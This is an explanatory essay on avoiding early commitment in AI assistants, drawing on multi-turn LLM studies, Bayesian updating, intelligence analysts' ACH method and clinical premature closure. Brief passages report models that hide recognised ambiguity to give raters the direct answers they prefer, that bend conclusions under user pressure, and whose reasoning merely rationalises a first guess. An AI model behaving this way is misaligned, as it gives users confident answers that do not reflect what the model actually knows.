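# Training AI assistants to keep competing hypotheses open

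## What early commitment is and what an assistant should do instead

Many requests to an AI assistant have more than one reasonable reading, and many problems have more than one possible cause. Early commitment means treating one of these possibilities as settled, in an answer or an action, before the evidence or the stakes justify it.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Correction*, describe a typical case. A user wants help polishing a memo for tomorrow's "review". The assistant assumes the review is a board meeting and returns a confident draft for executives. The user then explains that the memo is for an engineering postmortem, a meeting to work out why a software rollout failed. The assistant acknowledges this and adds root causes and mitigation steps, but the memo still reads as if it were for the board, playing down the failure and leaving the operational detail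 vague. This happens because the assistant patched a draft written for the wrong meeting. Forgetting does not explain the result, since the correction was explicit and only one turn old.

Here, a hypothesis is a possible answer to an open question about the world or about what the user meant. A differential list is the short list of hypotheses still considered possible, each with a weight. The term comes from differential diagnosis in medicine. For the memo, the list might have a board meeting at 40%, a postmortem at 30%, a staff appraisal at 20%, and the residual hypothesis, "something not on this list", at 10%. The residual hypothesis covers readings nobody has thought of. An assistant that immediately drafts for the board treats a 40% hypothesis as certain. Clinicians call this error premature closure, which means accepting a diagnosis before verifying it.

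Early commitment is associated with much lower accuracy. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal them turn by turn to 15 models. On coding and mathematics tasks, conversations averaged 30.9 out of 100 when the model first attempted a full answer in the opening fifth, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. Timing may partly reflect how hard each conversation was, so the comparison does not show that answering early caused the lower scores. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) comes closer to a causal test. On mathematics problems of the same kind, deleting the model's earlier replies from the conversation recovered part of the lost accuracy.

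Newer models still do worse when a task arrives over several messages. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested eight such models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Mean accuracy fell from 91.7% when the task came in a single message to 55.4% when the same task was spread over turns. The drop varied by task, with GPT-5.6 Luna going from 96% to 93% on code but from 94% to 43% on database queries.

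### Uncertainty about the world and about the user

In the memo example, the assistant is uncertain about what the user means. One question to the user would resolve this, but research into boards or postmortems would not. The uncertainty is different when a user says their home internet connection drops every evening. The request is clear, but the cause is unknown and could be, for example, a failing router or a congested line. Asking the user which it is would only produce another guess, so the assistant needs evidence. The user may be able to supply it by reporting something they can observe, such as whether their neighbours lose their connection too.

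A single confidence score doesn't show why an agent is unsure. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, gives the example of a shopping agent told to find a shirt, with no colour or size. Its confidence might be low because many similar shirts are on offer, in which case it should carry on with care, or because the request is incomplete, in which case it should ask. Matsnev therefore had agents report two numbers, one for confidence in the next action and one for how underspecified the request was, and made them ask whenever the second number passed a threshold. On simulated household tasks, half of them deliberately incomplete, these agents' F1 score for asking was on average 73% higher than that of agents that reported one number. Asking when needed raises the F1 score, and needless questions lower it.

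Statisticians have long distinguished epistemic uncertainty, which more knowledge would reduce, from aleatoric uncertainty, which nothing would reduce. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) argue in *Position* that this distinction fails in conversation, because the uncertainty in an underspecified question looks irreducible until the assistant asks about it. They recommend that the assistant ask clarifying questions when a request is incomplete and search outside documents (retrieval) when it lacks knowledge.

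Some cases are borderline. *AskStream* (2026), a video benchmark, includes questions that rest on a false premise about what the video shows, which the assistant should correct. It also includes outdated stored preferences, which the assistant should ask about again. An assistant can list only the readings it has the knowledge to produce. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) distinguishes the ambiguity in a question from the alternatives that a given model can reach. A model that can produce only one of four valid answers may not detect the ambiguity. The residual entry partly guards against this.

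### Bayes' rule and calibration

Bayes' rule describes how the weights on a list of hypotheses should change with evidence. In the failing connection example, suppose that 60 of 100 households with this complaint have a failing router and 40 have a congested line. The user reports that the neighbours have the same trouble, and later that restarting the router restored the connection.

| | Failing router | Congested line | Probability of congestion |
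|---|---|---|---|
| All households with the complaint | 60 | 40 | 40% |
| Those whose neighbours also lose their connection | 6 | 30 | 83% |
| Those among them where a restart helps | 5 | 10 | 67% |

Each report removes the households that do not match it, and the probability of a hypothesis is the share of the remaining households for which it is true. After the first report, 36 households remain, of which 30 have a congested line. The second report brings the probability of congestion part of the way back down. As a formula, P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E), where P(H) is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence E, and P(H | E), the posterior, is its probability afterwards. Odds make the arithmetic easier. The odds of congestion start at 40 to 60. The neighbours' trouble is 7.5 times as common with a congested line (75% against 10%), and multiplying the starting odds by 7.5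 gives 5 to 1, the same as the 30 to 6 in the table.

Suppose the user had instead said that video calls freeze, which happens in 54 of the 60 router households and 36 of the 40 others. The rate is 90% in both groups, so the odds don't change, but someone who already blamed the router might well count the frozen calls as confirmation. The analysis of competing hypotheses, a method for intelligence analysts, relies on looking for diagnostic evidence, which is more probable under some hypotheses than others. The table also has no column for a damaged cable, so every remaining household must count towards one of the two existing columns.

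Multiplication gives the same product in any order, so someone who follows the rule reaches the same conclusion whichever fact comes first, but people's conclusions depend on the order. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026) models an experiment in which participants see numbers one by one and infer the category behind them. After 30, 31 and 33, they settle on "numbers around 30" and keep that answer even when 24, 21, 36 and 39 suggest multiples of three. If the 31 comes late, they settle on multiples of three and disregard the 31. A distracting memory task made the anchoring stronger, and the researchers reproduced that effect by cutting the number of hypotheses in their program from 70 to 20.

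Lin and colleagues found order effects in assistants too. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded on 50.0% of tasks when the clarified request came first and 42.8% when the ambiguous version came first, although it had equivalent information by the end in both cases. They acknowledge that a general bias towards recent text could explain some of the gap. Another run of the same model judged the results.

The weights must also be calibrated, meaning that claims made at 70% confidence are true about 70% of the time. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. If an assistant makes 60 claims at 70% confidence and gets 42 right, that group has no gap. If it makes 40 more at 90% and gets 30 right, that group's gap is 15 points and the overall error is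 6 points.

Calibration alone is not enough. An assistant that told all 100 households "60% router, 40% line" would be perfectly calibrated but of little use to any of them. Its probabilities should also distinguish router faults from line faults as evidence arrives. Proper scoring rules, which give a forecaster the best expected score for reporting what it believes, reward both calibration and the ability to distinguish cases.

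Reasoning at length does not guarantee that a model avoids early commitment. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) describes an idealised mechanism called "hypothesis lock-in". The model draws a first guess, then writes reasoning conditioned on that guess, which makes contradicting words improbable. When it finally states its confidence, the preceding text favours the guess and looks like evidence for it, even though the model generated that text from the guess.

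### How training shapes the habit

Developers train an assistant in two broad stages. In pretraining, they train a neural network to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. The network can then continue a passage in many plausible ways. Post-training turns it into an assistant. People rate or compare its answers, and developers commonly train a second model to predict those ratings. For mathematics and code, an automatic check of the final answer can replace that model. Each output gets a numerical score, the reward, and reinforcement learning (RL) adjusts the assistant to produce more of what scored well.

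What training rewards therefore matters a great deal. Piriyakulkij and colleagues avoided heavily post-trained reasoning models when they needed a source of hypotheses, reasoning that such models aim for one reward-maximising answer, while the task called for many plausible ones. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found that they often recognised ambiguity but rarely asked about it. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When given only the question, they typically answered more than 95% of the time, and even the Claude models, which asked most often, posed a clarifying question in at most about 5% of ambiguous cases. Su and Cardie suspect that training is responsible here too, because human raters prefer direct answers and models therefore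 learn to keep quiet about ambiguity. This is plausible but remains a conjecture, since they did not vary the training.

The reluctance persists in later models. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), a model must place the piece that its partner describes. GPT-5.5 asked so few questions that the researchers could not establish whether it asked them when the descriptions were ambiguous.

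### Chamberlin and Platt

The advice to hold several explanations at once comes from the geologist T. C. Chamberlin. In *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses* (1890), he warned that a scientist who thinks of an explanation soon feels a parent's affection for it. The scientist then notices facts that fit and overlooks those that don't, and a premature explanation grows by stages into a "ruling theory". Calling it a working hypothesis does not help much, because the scientist can grow just as fond of one. Chamberlin's remedy was to develop every reasonable explanation together, so that the investigator is like a parent of several children and has no favourite.

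Chamberlin's other reason was that several causes can act together. Researchers had attributed the Great Lakes basins to old river valleys, excavation by ice, or sagging of the earth's crust, and he thought each explanation was partly right. An investigator with only one hypothesis finds its cause at work and stops looking for others. The weights in a differential list add up to 100% only if the entries exclude one another, so a combination of causes, such as a failing router on a congested line, needs its own entry.

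Platt's *Strong Inference* (1964) added a procedure in which a scientist devises alternative hypotheses, designs and runs an experiment whose possible outcomes would each exclude at least one of them, and repeats the process with whatever survives. Platt, a biophysicist, wanted several hypotheses mainly for speed, since he regarded any conclusion that excludes nothing as insecure. He quotes the physicist Leo Szilard, who told a conference that there were only about five ways in which cells might make proteins, and that a few experiments would distinguish them. Platt also extended Chamberlin's point about affection to relations between scientists, arguing that disproof becomes a conflict between ideas, rather than between people, when each scientist holds several theories instead of one.

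Platt supports his argument with successes from molecular biology and high-energy physics, but he doesn't count the methodical laboratories that got nowhere. A later essay, *Strong Inference: Rationale or Inspiration?*, reports that he has been severely criticised for idealising those fields and for his history and philosophy of science. In *Revisiting Chamberlin*, Elliott and Brook (2007) suggest that even many of Chamberlin's supporters may not fully appreciate the historical basis of his method.

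Chamberlin's advice might carry over to an assistant even if it feels no affection for its hypotheses, because it generates each reply from a context that contains its own earlier replies, and these bias it toward its first guess. One small trial fits Chamberlin's prediction well. *Follow the Clues, Frame the Truth* (2026) tested a system for recognising emotions in short video clips. The system did worse when it had to state one hypothesis before checking the evidence than when it stated none, and it did best with two. A third hypothesis tended to overlap with the others, and a fourth led the system to read too much into clips of a few seconds.

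### What alternatives cost

Chamberlin admitted that keeping several hypotheses open has drawbacks. Parallel lines of thought are hard to put into words because language presents only one line at a time. A person who responds to every small piece of evidence may vacillate, and following a worse policy steadily can work better than wavering between better ones. He compared such a mind to a chemist's balance, which is too sensitive for weighing coarse goods. He thought a quick decision with some error was often better than a precise one that came late.

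The first guess is also often good enough. If the most likely reading of a request is right 90% of the time, an assistant that always checks will interrupt nine users unnecessarily for every one it spares a correction. In a small test by Lin and colleagues, answering directly led to a wrong commitment in only 40% of cases, even though the requests were deliberately ambiguous. Detecting ambiguity is unreliable too. Su and Cardie's models were noticeably worse at recognising clear questions than ambiguous ones, so an assistant that asked whenever it judged a question ambiguous would bother people whose questions were clear.

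Lengthening a conversation can itself lower accuracy. When Chen and colleagues added two user messages that went over an existing requirement without changing it, accuracy fell by a further 4.4 points. Those messages were not replies to an assistant's question, so the figure is only a rough guide to how much asking one would lower accuracy, but it is evidence that an extra exchange can do so.

### The target behaviour

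Lin and colleagues sketch a protocol in which the assistant lists the details that are still open, asks about any that would change the answer by more than a set threshold, and otherwise proceeds on the most probable hypothesis. After a correction, it discards the hypotheses that the correction contradicts and rewrites the answer from scratch. In their small test, asking first removed wrong commitments but left traces of the old reading in some answers. Asking first and then regenerating the answer from the clarified request removed the traces as well. But the threshold doesn't reflect how improbable an alternative is or how much the question burdens the user. A specification that accounts for both has five parts.

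1. Hold. When several hypotheses are possible and would lead to different replies, keep a differential list with weights and a residual entry. If they all lead to the same reply, give it.
2. Update. After each message or test result, reweight every hypothesis by how probable that evidence is under it. Evidence that fits all of them equally well changes nothing.
3. Ask. Put a question to the user when the doubt is about the user's meaning, and look for diagnostic evidence when it is about the world. Do either only if a likely enough result would change the reply by enough to repay the delay.
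4. Commit. Act on the leading hypothesis, and answer plainly, once its weight is high enough for the stakes. A draft that the user can throw away needs much less certainty than the deletion of files.
5. Reopen. When later evidence contradicts the hypothesis behind an answer, go back to the list and rebuild the answer from there, including the parts that the user's correction did not mention.

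## How intelligence analysts compare hypotheses, and whether the method works

Intelligence analysts often have to choose between explanations using scattered and unreliable reports, and favouring one explanation can bias how they read the rest. The best-known procedure for preventing this is the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), developed by Richards Heuer of the CIA. His book *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) collects articles he wrote for the agency's analysts between 1978 and 1986. In the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, he writes that most analysts pick the answer that seems most likely, check whether the evidence supports it, and stop if it does. But most of this evidence usually fits other answers as well.

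According to *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018), reviewers partly blamed intelligence failures for the September 11 attacks and the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A 2004 law then required US agencies to use structured techniques, and other Western countries made similar reforms. A US government handbook calls analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) highly effective but cites no evidence for this.

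### The eight steps

Few people can keep several hypotheses in mind while checking every item of evidence against each of them, so ACH puts the comparison on paper.

1. List the hypotheses. Analysts with different backgrounds name every possibility before anyone judges how likely it is, because nobody can choose an answer that nobody has thought of. A hypothesis without evidence stays on the list until something counts against it. In 1998 US intelligence saw no indication that India would soon test a nuclear weapon. Heuer objects that a country hiding its preparations would give little indication of them.
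2. List the evidence, including assumptions and things that are missing. For each hypothesis, the analyst asks what should be visible if it were true. People tend to notice what a report contains and overlook what it lacks.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Working along one row at a time, mark whether that item is consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis. This shows which items are diagnostic. Heuer's example, with invented evidence, asks whether Iraq would retaliate for a US bombing in 1993. A public statement by Saddam Hussein fits every answer, since he might say one thing and do another. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents are likelier if Iraq is planning to retaliate.
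4. Refine the matrix. Delete evidence that does not discriminate, which would otherwise make a favourite look well supported, and keep it in a separate record. Add hypotheses that are missing, and merge any that the evidence cannot tell apart.
5. Rank the hypotheses by working down the columns. The one with the least evidence against it comes first. Almost any reasonable hypothesis can collect a long list of consistent facts, while a single solid inconsistency may be enough to reject it.
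6. Test how sensitive the ranking is. Find the few items that drive it and ask what would follow if they were wrong, or if an adversary had planted them. Analyses often fail because of an assumption that nobody questioned.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, including the losers. Whoever acts on the report may need a fallback plan, and "probably true" can mean anything from 55% to 85%.
8. Name future events that would change the ranking. An analyst who has done so in advance will find it harder to explain them away.

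Heuer also let analysts write in each cell of the matrix the probability of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis were true. This is P(E | H) in Bayes' rule, so analysts would then need only base rates and some multiplication to get a posterior for every hypothesis. Step 5 instead has them count minuses. Heuer called the count a rough ranking and told analysts that they, not the matrix, must make the decision. Trainers later taught a version that turned the count into a score, with −1 for inconsistent evidence, −2 for highly inconsistent evidence and 0 for consistent evidence.

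### A worked case with four tribes

Mandel and colleagues devised a task that shows what this score leaves out. The analyst has to say which of four fictional tribes a captured man belongs to. The tribes make up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the region's population, which are the base rates, or the probabilities before any evidence about the man. The analyst also knows how common 12 features are in each tribe and which of those features the man has.

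The table shows what percentage of each tribe matches the man on each feature. The scores in brackets show how an analyst might apply ACH, giving −2 where 10% of the tribe matches, −1 where 25% to 40% does, and 0 above that. These cut-offs are illustrative and come from neither Heuer nor the study.

| The man | Acanda | Bango | Conda | Dengo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is under 40 | 10% (−2) | 10% (−2) | 90% | 90% |
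| uses social media | 75% | 50% | 25% (−1) | 50% |
| speaks Zebin | 50% | 75% | 50% | 25% (−1) |
| has a job | 25% (−1) | 25% (−1) | 10% (−2) | 10% (−2) |
| does not practise a religion | 10% (−2) | 10% (−2) | 90% | 90% |
| is not from a large family | 75% | 50% | 25% (−1) | 50% |
| was not educated to age 16 | 50% | 75% | 50% | 25% (−1) |
| does not have high social status | 25% (−1) | 25% (−1) | 10% (−2) | 10% (−2) |
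| speaks Zimban | 75% | 25% (−1) | 75% | 25% (−1) |
| has no political affiliation | 25% (−1) | 75% | 25% (−1) | 75% |
| wears traditional clothing | 75% | 50% | 60% | 40% (−1) |
| does not have fair skin | 75% | 50% | 60% | 40% (−1) |
| **ACH score** | −7 | −7 | −7 | −9 |
| **Posterior, equal base rates** | 36% | 16% | 33% | 15% |
| **Posterior, actual base rates** | 8% | 15% | 46% | 31% |

If the features are independent within each tribe, multiplying down a column gives the share of that tribe that matches the man on all 12. This is about 9.3 people in a million for Acanda and 3.8 for Dengo. In a region of 100 million people, about 46 Acanda, 82 Bango, 256 Conda and 171 Dengo would match. The man is therefore most likely Conda, with Dengo second.

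The ACH score ranks Dengo last and ties the other three tribes. Dengo does fit the description worst, but it is also the largest tribe, and none of the eight steps involves taking size into account. Acanda and Bango tie even though the description fits Acanda 2.25 times as well. Traditional clothing and darker skin are each found in 75% of Acanda and 50% of Bango, and the other differences between the two tribes cancel out. The score misses Acanda's better fit because it counts only inconsistencies, and these are differences in support.

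The result also depends on the cut-offs. If a 40% match counted as neutral, all four tribes would tie at −7. Mandel and colleagues describe three imaginary analysts who agree about the evidence but differ on when to score an inconsistency as −2. One ranks hypothesis A below B, another ranks them equal, and the third ranks A above B.

Mandel and colleagues suspect that the score rests on a misreading of the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that evidence can refute a universal claim but never prove it. For example, one black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white. Intelligence questions are usually about a particular case, such as whether Iran is developing a nuclear weapon. A single fact will seldom settle such a question, but evidence can make an answer more or less likely.

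### The trial with 50 analysts

Mandel and colleagues gave this task to 50 UK intelligence analysts with an average of 14 months' experience. They randomly assigned half to take a half-day course in ACH and then follow the eight steps. The others could approach the task as they liked and took the course afterwards. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, then examined the notes the same analysts had made while working.

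| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the probabilities | 26 points | 21 points |
| Sum of the probabilities for the four tribes | 177% | 154% |
| Correlation between rated and actual usefulness of the features | .68 | .17 |
| Used the base rates | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Chose the most probable tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

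The error is the average gap between an analyst's probability for a tribe and the Bayesian probability. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 2 points in favour of ACH to 11 points against, so the trial does not show that ACH does harm, but a large benefit on this task is unlikely. Neither group did well, given that answering 25% for every tribe would have produced an error of only about 13 points.

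Much of the error came from probabilities that added up to far more than 100%. When the same analysts judged only whether the man came from a friendly or a hostile tribe, their two answers added up to nearly 100%. People tend to give a possibility more total probability when it is split into parts. ACH does nothing to prevent this, because it scores each hypothesis separately and never requires the results to add up to 100%. ACH is mainly a method for ranking hypotheses, but the analysts who used it did not rank the tribes significantly better either.

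ACH clearly made the analysts better at judging which features were diagnostic. But in the ACH group, analysts who judged this well were no more accurate about the tribes than those who judged it poorly, whereas in the other group they were. Mandel and colleagues suggest that working row by row focuses analysts on the evidence but leaves combining it to a crude score. They had not predicted this result and call for an attempt to replicate it.

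Dhami and colleagues found that only 5 of the 25 trained analysts ranked the tribes by inconsistent evidence alone, as the course had taught. Another 19 also counted consistent evidence. The trial therefore tested what analysts do after half a day of training, which is not quite the same as testing the written procedure. Following the procedure more strictly would probably not have helped, given how it scores Dengo.

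The untrained analysts also showed little of the bias that ACH is supposed to correct. All 25 considered all four tribes, 16 drew a matrix without being told to, and only 4 of the 20 whose method was clear relied on supporting evidence alone.

### Trials with less tidy evidence

Real intelligence rarely comes with exact percentages. In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004) used a more realistic case, the 1989 explosion that killed sailors aboard the battleship USS Iowa. (A journal republished the study in 2008 with Paul Lehner as first author.) Twenty-four employees of a research company read 60 pieces of evidence about three possible causes, in four rounds. The early rounds favoured two of them, an error in loading the gun and sabotage. Later evidence weakened both, and the researchers judged that a spark from friction was then the best-supported cause.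 Both groups still finished with most confidence in the loading error.

Cheikes and colleagues tested whether analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) reduces confirmation bias, which they measured by how closely people's confidence in a hypothesis predicted their ratings of the next round of evidence. The correlation was .28 with ACH and .36 without, and the difference was not significant. Among people who had never worked as analysts, it was .19 with ACH and .77 without, but only seven people were in the first group and five in the second. Experienced analysts got no benefit. The ACH group also rated each item as they read it, while the others rated everything at the end, so the groups differed in timing as well as method. Their report mentions one earlier experiment, in which ACH helped analysts solve one problem but not another.

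Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, ran a much larger trial, but with 227 Canadian graduates instead of analysts. Participants judged whether a graffiti suspect was a gang member or a street artist. Their evidence was a background check, worded as "likely" or "highly likely", and reports from two informants whom the police had graded for reliability. Participants first gave the probability they attached to each phrase and grade, so the researchers could apply Bayes' rule to each person's own figures.

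Suppose a participant takes "likely" to mean 75%, and expects a weak informant to be right 55% of the time and a strong one 95% of the time. The background check and the weak informant point to a street artist, and the strong informant points to a gang member. The odds of a street artist start at 3 to 1, rise to about 3.7 to 1 after the weak report, and fall to about 0.19 to 1 after the strong one. The probability that the suspect is a gang member is then 84%.

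People who used analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) came no closer to the answers their own figures implied than people who used no method. Both groups were too cautious. After rescaling to 100%, their probabilities were on average 13 points from an even split, while their own figures implied 33. Each case also had a mirror image with the two labels swapped. Answers that should have matched differed by 22 points with ACH and 18 without, but the difference between the groups was borderline. ACH users also gave weight to evidence they had rated no better than a coin toss. The researchers estimated that it moved their scores about a third as much as perfectly reliable evidence did. Because the cases had no known answers, the trial measured whether judgements were consistent with one another, not whether they were true.

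Karvetski and Mandel also review an experiment built on an intelligence scenario, in which ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor order effects.

*Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) compared ACH with a method based on Bayes' rule. Karvetski and Mandel report that ACH made people's probabilities less consistent and did not make them significantly more accurate than those of a control group. ACH also encouraged double counting. Participants tended to score two features that always occurred together as independent evidence, and pointing out the overlap made this worse.

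Even the layout of the matrix may be a poor choice. In a later experiment, 161 students and staff at a UK university saw evidence already marked as consistent or inconsistent. Most took the evidence against each hypothesis into account when the hypotheses were in rows, but most chose the hypothesis with more support when they saw Heuer's layout or plain text. The experiment tested only the layout, not the rest of the procedure.

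### Correcting the numbers afterwards

Mandel and colleagues also tried correcting the analysts' answers without changing how they worked. Suppose an analyst gives four hypotheses probabilities of 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, which add up to 120%. Subtracting 5 points from each gives 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%, the closest set that adds up to 100%. On the tribes task, this correction reduced the average error across both groups from 23 points to 15 and removed almost all of the difference between the groups. Dividing each probability by the total is simpler and reduced the error slightly more, to 13 points.

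Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts reduced the error to 9 points, with most of the gain coming from the first three analysts. Some of the gain has little to do with expertise, since averaging random answers reduced the error by a similar amount. Random answers average out to about 25% for each tribe, which is a fairly good answer here. But averaging also put the tribes in a better order only when the answers came from analysts, so the analysts evidently had some knowledge that their individual errors had hidden.

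These corrections have had limited testing, since the figures come from one task with one right answer. Mandel and colleagues also point to a classified US prediction market, where pooled forecasts were more accurate than conventional analysis. Mandel (2019) later advised some scepticism about that comparison and about whether pooling explained the result.

Another remedy is to teach analysts how to calculate probabilities. Mandel (2015), in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, briefly taught 43 analysts to lay out and combine the information in a problem, and their probability estimates became more consistent with Bayes' rule. Karvetski and Mandel report that the share who always chose the hypothesis they had rated more probable rose from 53% to 83%. The analysts were retested immediately after the lesson, so the study did not measure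 whether the improvement lasted.

### The case for ACH

In ACH's defense, these trials left out much of what it is for. The tasks supplied the hypotheses, so they could not show whether a group working through step 1 would think of more. The method may help most at that step, as the Indian nuclear test suggests, although Heuer chose that example with hindsight. The tasks also gave analysts little reason to look for missing evidence or suspect deception.

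Mandel and colleagues reply that they see no reason why a method that fails on an easy problem should succeed on a less clear one. This argument is persuasive about weighing evidence, which is harder when the evidence is vague, but less so about finding hypotheses, which the easy problem did not require. Still, agencies have taught ACH for years on the assumption that it works, so it is up to its supporters to test the untested parts.

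ACH also leaves an audit trail. A colleague who disagrees with the conclusion can find the cell in the matrix where the disagreement starts, which is hard to do with an essay. But this is useful only if the conclusion follows from the matrix. For 9 of the 25 trained analysts it did not, so a reviewer would have been checking reasoning that had not produced the answer.

### What an assistant should take from it

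There appears to be no published trial of ACH with language models, so any lesson for an assistant has to come from the human results and the logic of the method. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) gives one reason for caution. It tested fourteen frontier models on data analysis and found that those most likely to reach correct conclusions under neutral conditions were often the most easily swayed by pressure towards a particular answer. A model that changes its conclusion under pressure from a user could change the entries in an ACH matrix just as easily.

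Some parts of ACH are still worth copying. One is listing several hypotheses before weighing any of them, though the trials provide no evidence that this improves answers or that it doesn't. Another is checking each piece of evidence against every hypothesis. This habit has the best experimental support, since the analysts who used ACH were much better at recognising useful evidence.

The assistant should also say what would change its mind. If it blames a congested line for a failing home internet connection, it can add that if the neighbours stay online during the next outage, that would suggest the router is at fault instead. The evidence for this step is thin. Of the 68 indicators that the trained analysts proposed, 22 could support their conclusion, 19 could undermine it and 27 could do either, so the instruction did not lead them to look mainly for signs that they were wrong. An assistant's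 instructions should explicitly ask for signs that its conclusion is wrong.

An assistant can run Bayes' rule as code, so the scoring rule is not worth copying. Counting minus signs saves arithmetic for people working by hand, but it leaves out base rates and supporting evidence, which Bayes' rule includes. The assistant should also treat two reports of the same fact as one. The hard part is estimating the probabilities for each cell. The analysts in the tribes task were given those probabilities, but an assistant will usually have to guess them.

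## How clinicians try not to settle on a diagnosis too soon

Like intelligence analysts, doctors choose between explanations using incomplete evidence. But doctors can usually question the patient again or order a test, and later findings sometimes show whether they were right. Medical researchers have run dozens of trials of ways to keep doctors from settling on a diagnosis too soon, although most used written cases or simulators instead of real patients.

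### Making a differential diagnosis

Chew, van Merrienboer and Durning (2019), in *Perception of the usability and implementation of a metacognitive mnemonic*, describe two steps in diagnosis. The doctor first generates hypotheses quickly, mostly by recognising that the patient's complaints resemble diseases the doctor knows. The doctor then evaluates them more slowly, gathering facts for and against each. The two steps alternate, since a new fact may bring another disease to mind.

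A man with chest pain and breathlessness may be having a heart attack, or he may have a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Breathlessness fits both, so asking more about it helps little. Squeezing pain that spreads to the arm suggests a heart attack, while a swollen leg suggests an embolism.

Doctors also keep unlikely but dangerous diagnoses on the list. Chew and colleagues studied a four-item checklist called TWED, whose first item is whether the patient could have any condition that threatens life or limb. A doctor may therefore test a less likely hypothesis first when missing it would be more dangerous. Suppose a patient has a 90% chance of a strained muscle and a 5% chance of a heart attack. The doctor first orders an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, because a missed heart attack can kill, while a strain can wait. Of 100 such patients,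 95 would spend a few minutes on a test they did not need, and five would have a chance of early treatment.

Before settling on the leading diagnosis, a doctor checks whether it explains everything. One doctor in the study by Chew and colleagues saw a patient who seemed to have an ordinary respiratory infection but was sitting in a wheelchair, which such an infection would not explain. When the doctor asked about the wheelchair, the family said the patient had suddenly lost the ability to walk about two hours earlier.

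### Premature closure and the problem of hindsight

Doctors who skip that last check risk premature closure. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory's *Diagnostic Error in Acute Care* (2010) gives the example of a patient with abdominal pain whom an emergency department diagnosed with a urinary tract infection and sent home. The next day, another hospital found a ruptured appendix.

The best-known figures come from *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber and colleagues, 2005), which examined 100 diagnostic errors found through autopsies, quality checks and voluntary reports. Faults in thinking contributed to 74 of them and faults in the organisation, such as poor communication, to 65. Premature closure was the most common single cause, while inadequate knowledge was uncommon. The 74 errors include those involving any fault in thinking, not just premature closure. Each error had about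 six contributing factors on average, so preventing premature closure would not necessarily have prevented the error.

Graber and colleagues knew that every diagnosis in their sample was wrong, which makes it easy to see a doctor's decision to stop as premature. They also did not compare these doctors with others who stopped just as early and were right. *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* uses pairs of cases in which a trainee overlooks the same plausible alternative, but the patient recovers in only one. A review of errors would include only the case in which the patient did not recover, so it can show that premature closure is common among errors, but not how often stopping early leads to one. Reviewers may also disagree about which biases a case shows, as they did in an experiment that Norman (2026) cites in *The stories the data can tell*.

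Braun, Zwaan and colleagues (2017), in *Diagnostic errors by medical students*, tracked which information 88 students opened in eight online cases and asked them to explain their answers. They attributed 24% of the 304 wrong diagnoses to poor skills, such as misreading an X-ray, 16% to missing knowledge and only 10% to premature closure. They suggest that Graber and colleagues had less information about the doctors' reasoning and may have mistaken gaps in knowledge for premature closure.

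Experienced doctors know more, so premature closure might account for a larger share of their errors. In *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology* (Frey, Braun and colleagues, 2023), 24 physicians worked through difficult cases of hormone disorders. Premature closure accounted for 17% of their 52 errors and missing knowledge for 15%. The physicians' median confidence was 8 out of 10 whether they were right or wrong, so it was a poor guide to when to stop considering other diagnoses.

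### A distracting finding, early or late

Experimenters can plant a misleading clue instead of looking for one afterwards. In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 58 fourth-year medical students 12 short written cases based on real patients. They added a salient distracting finding (an eye-catching detail that suggests a different disease) to some of the cases. For example, a man with liver cirrhosis had undergone surgery for prostate cancer five years earlier, which could lead students to conclude that the cancer had returned.

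Each student saw four cases with the distractor at the beginning, four with it at the end and four without it. The history, physical examination and laboratory results appeared on separate screens, so the researchers could time the reading. Students should read the rest of a case faster if an early distractor makes them settle on a diagnosis, and more slowly if it makes them weigh two competing diagnoses.

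| | No distractor | Distractor at the end | Distractor at the beginning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, with half marks for partly correct answers | 27% | 17% | 11% |
| Wrong diagnoses that matched the distractor | 13% | 30% | 33% |
| Reading time per word | 0.490 seconds | 0.463 seconds | 0.436 seconds |

The distractor lowered accuracy in either position and more than doubled the wrong diagnoses that matched it. Only the early distractor significantly shortened reading time, by 11%, or about 8 seconds on a 150-word case. Students sped up most on the physical examination, where they spent 16% less time per word. This fits premature closure and gives no sign that students were weighing two diagnoses. Al Essa and colleagues acknowledge that students may instead have kept reading but looked mainly for facts that confirmed their first idea.

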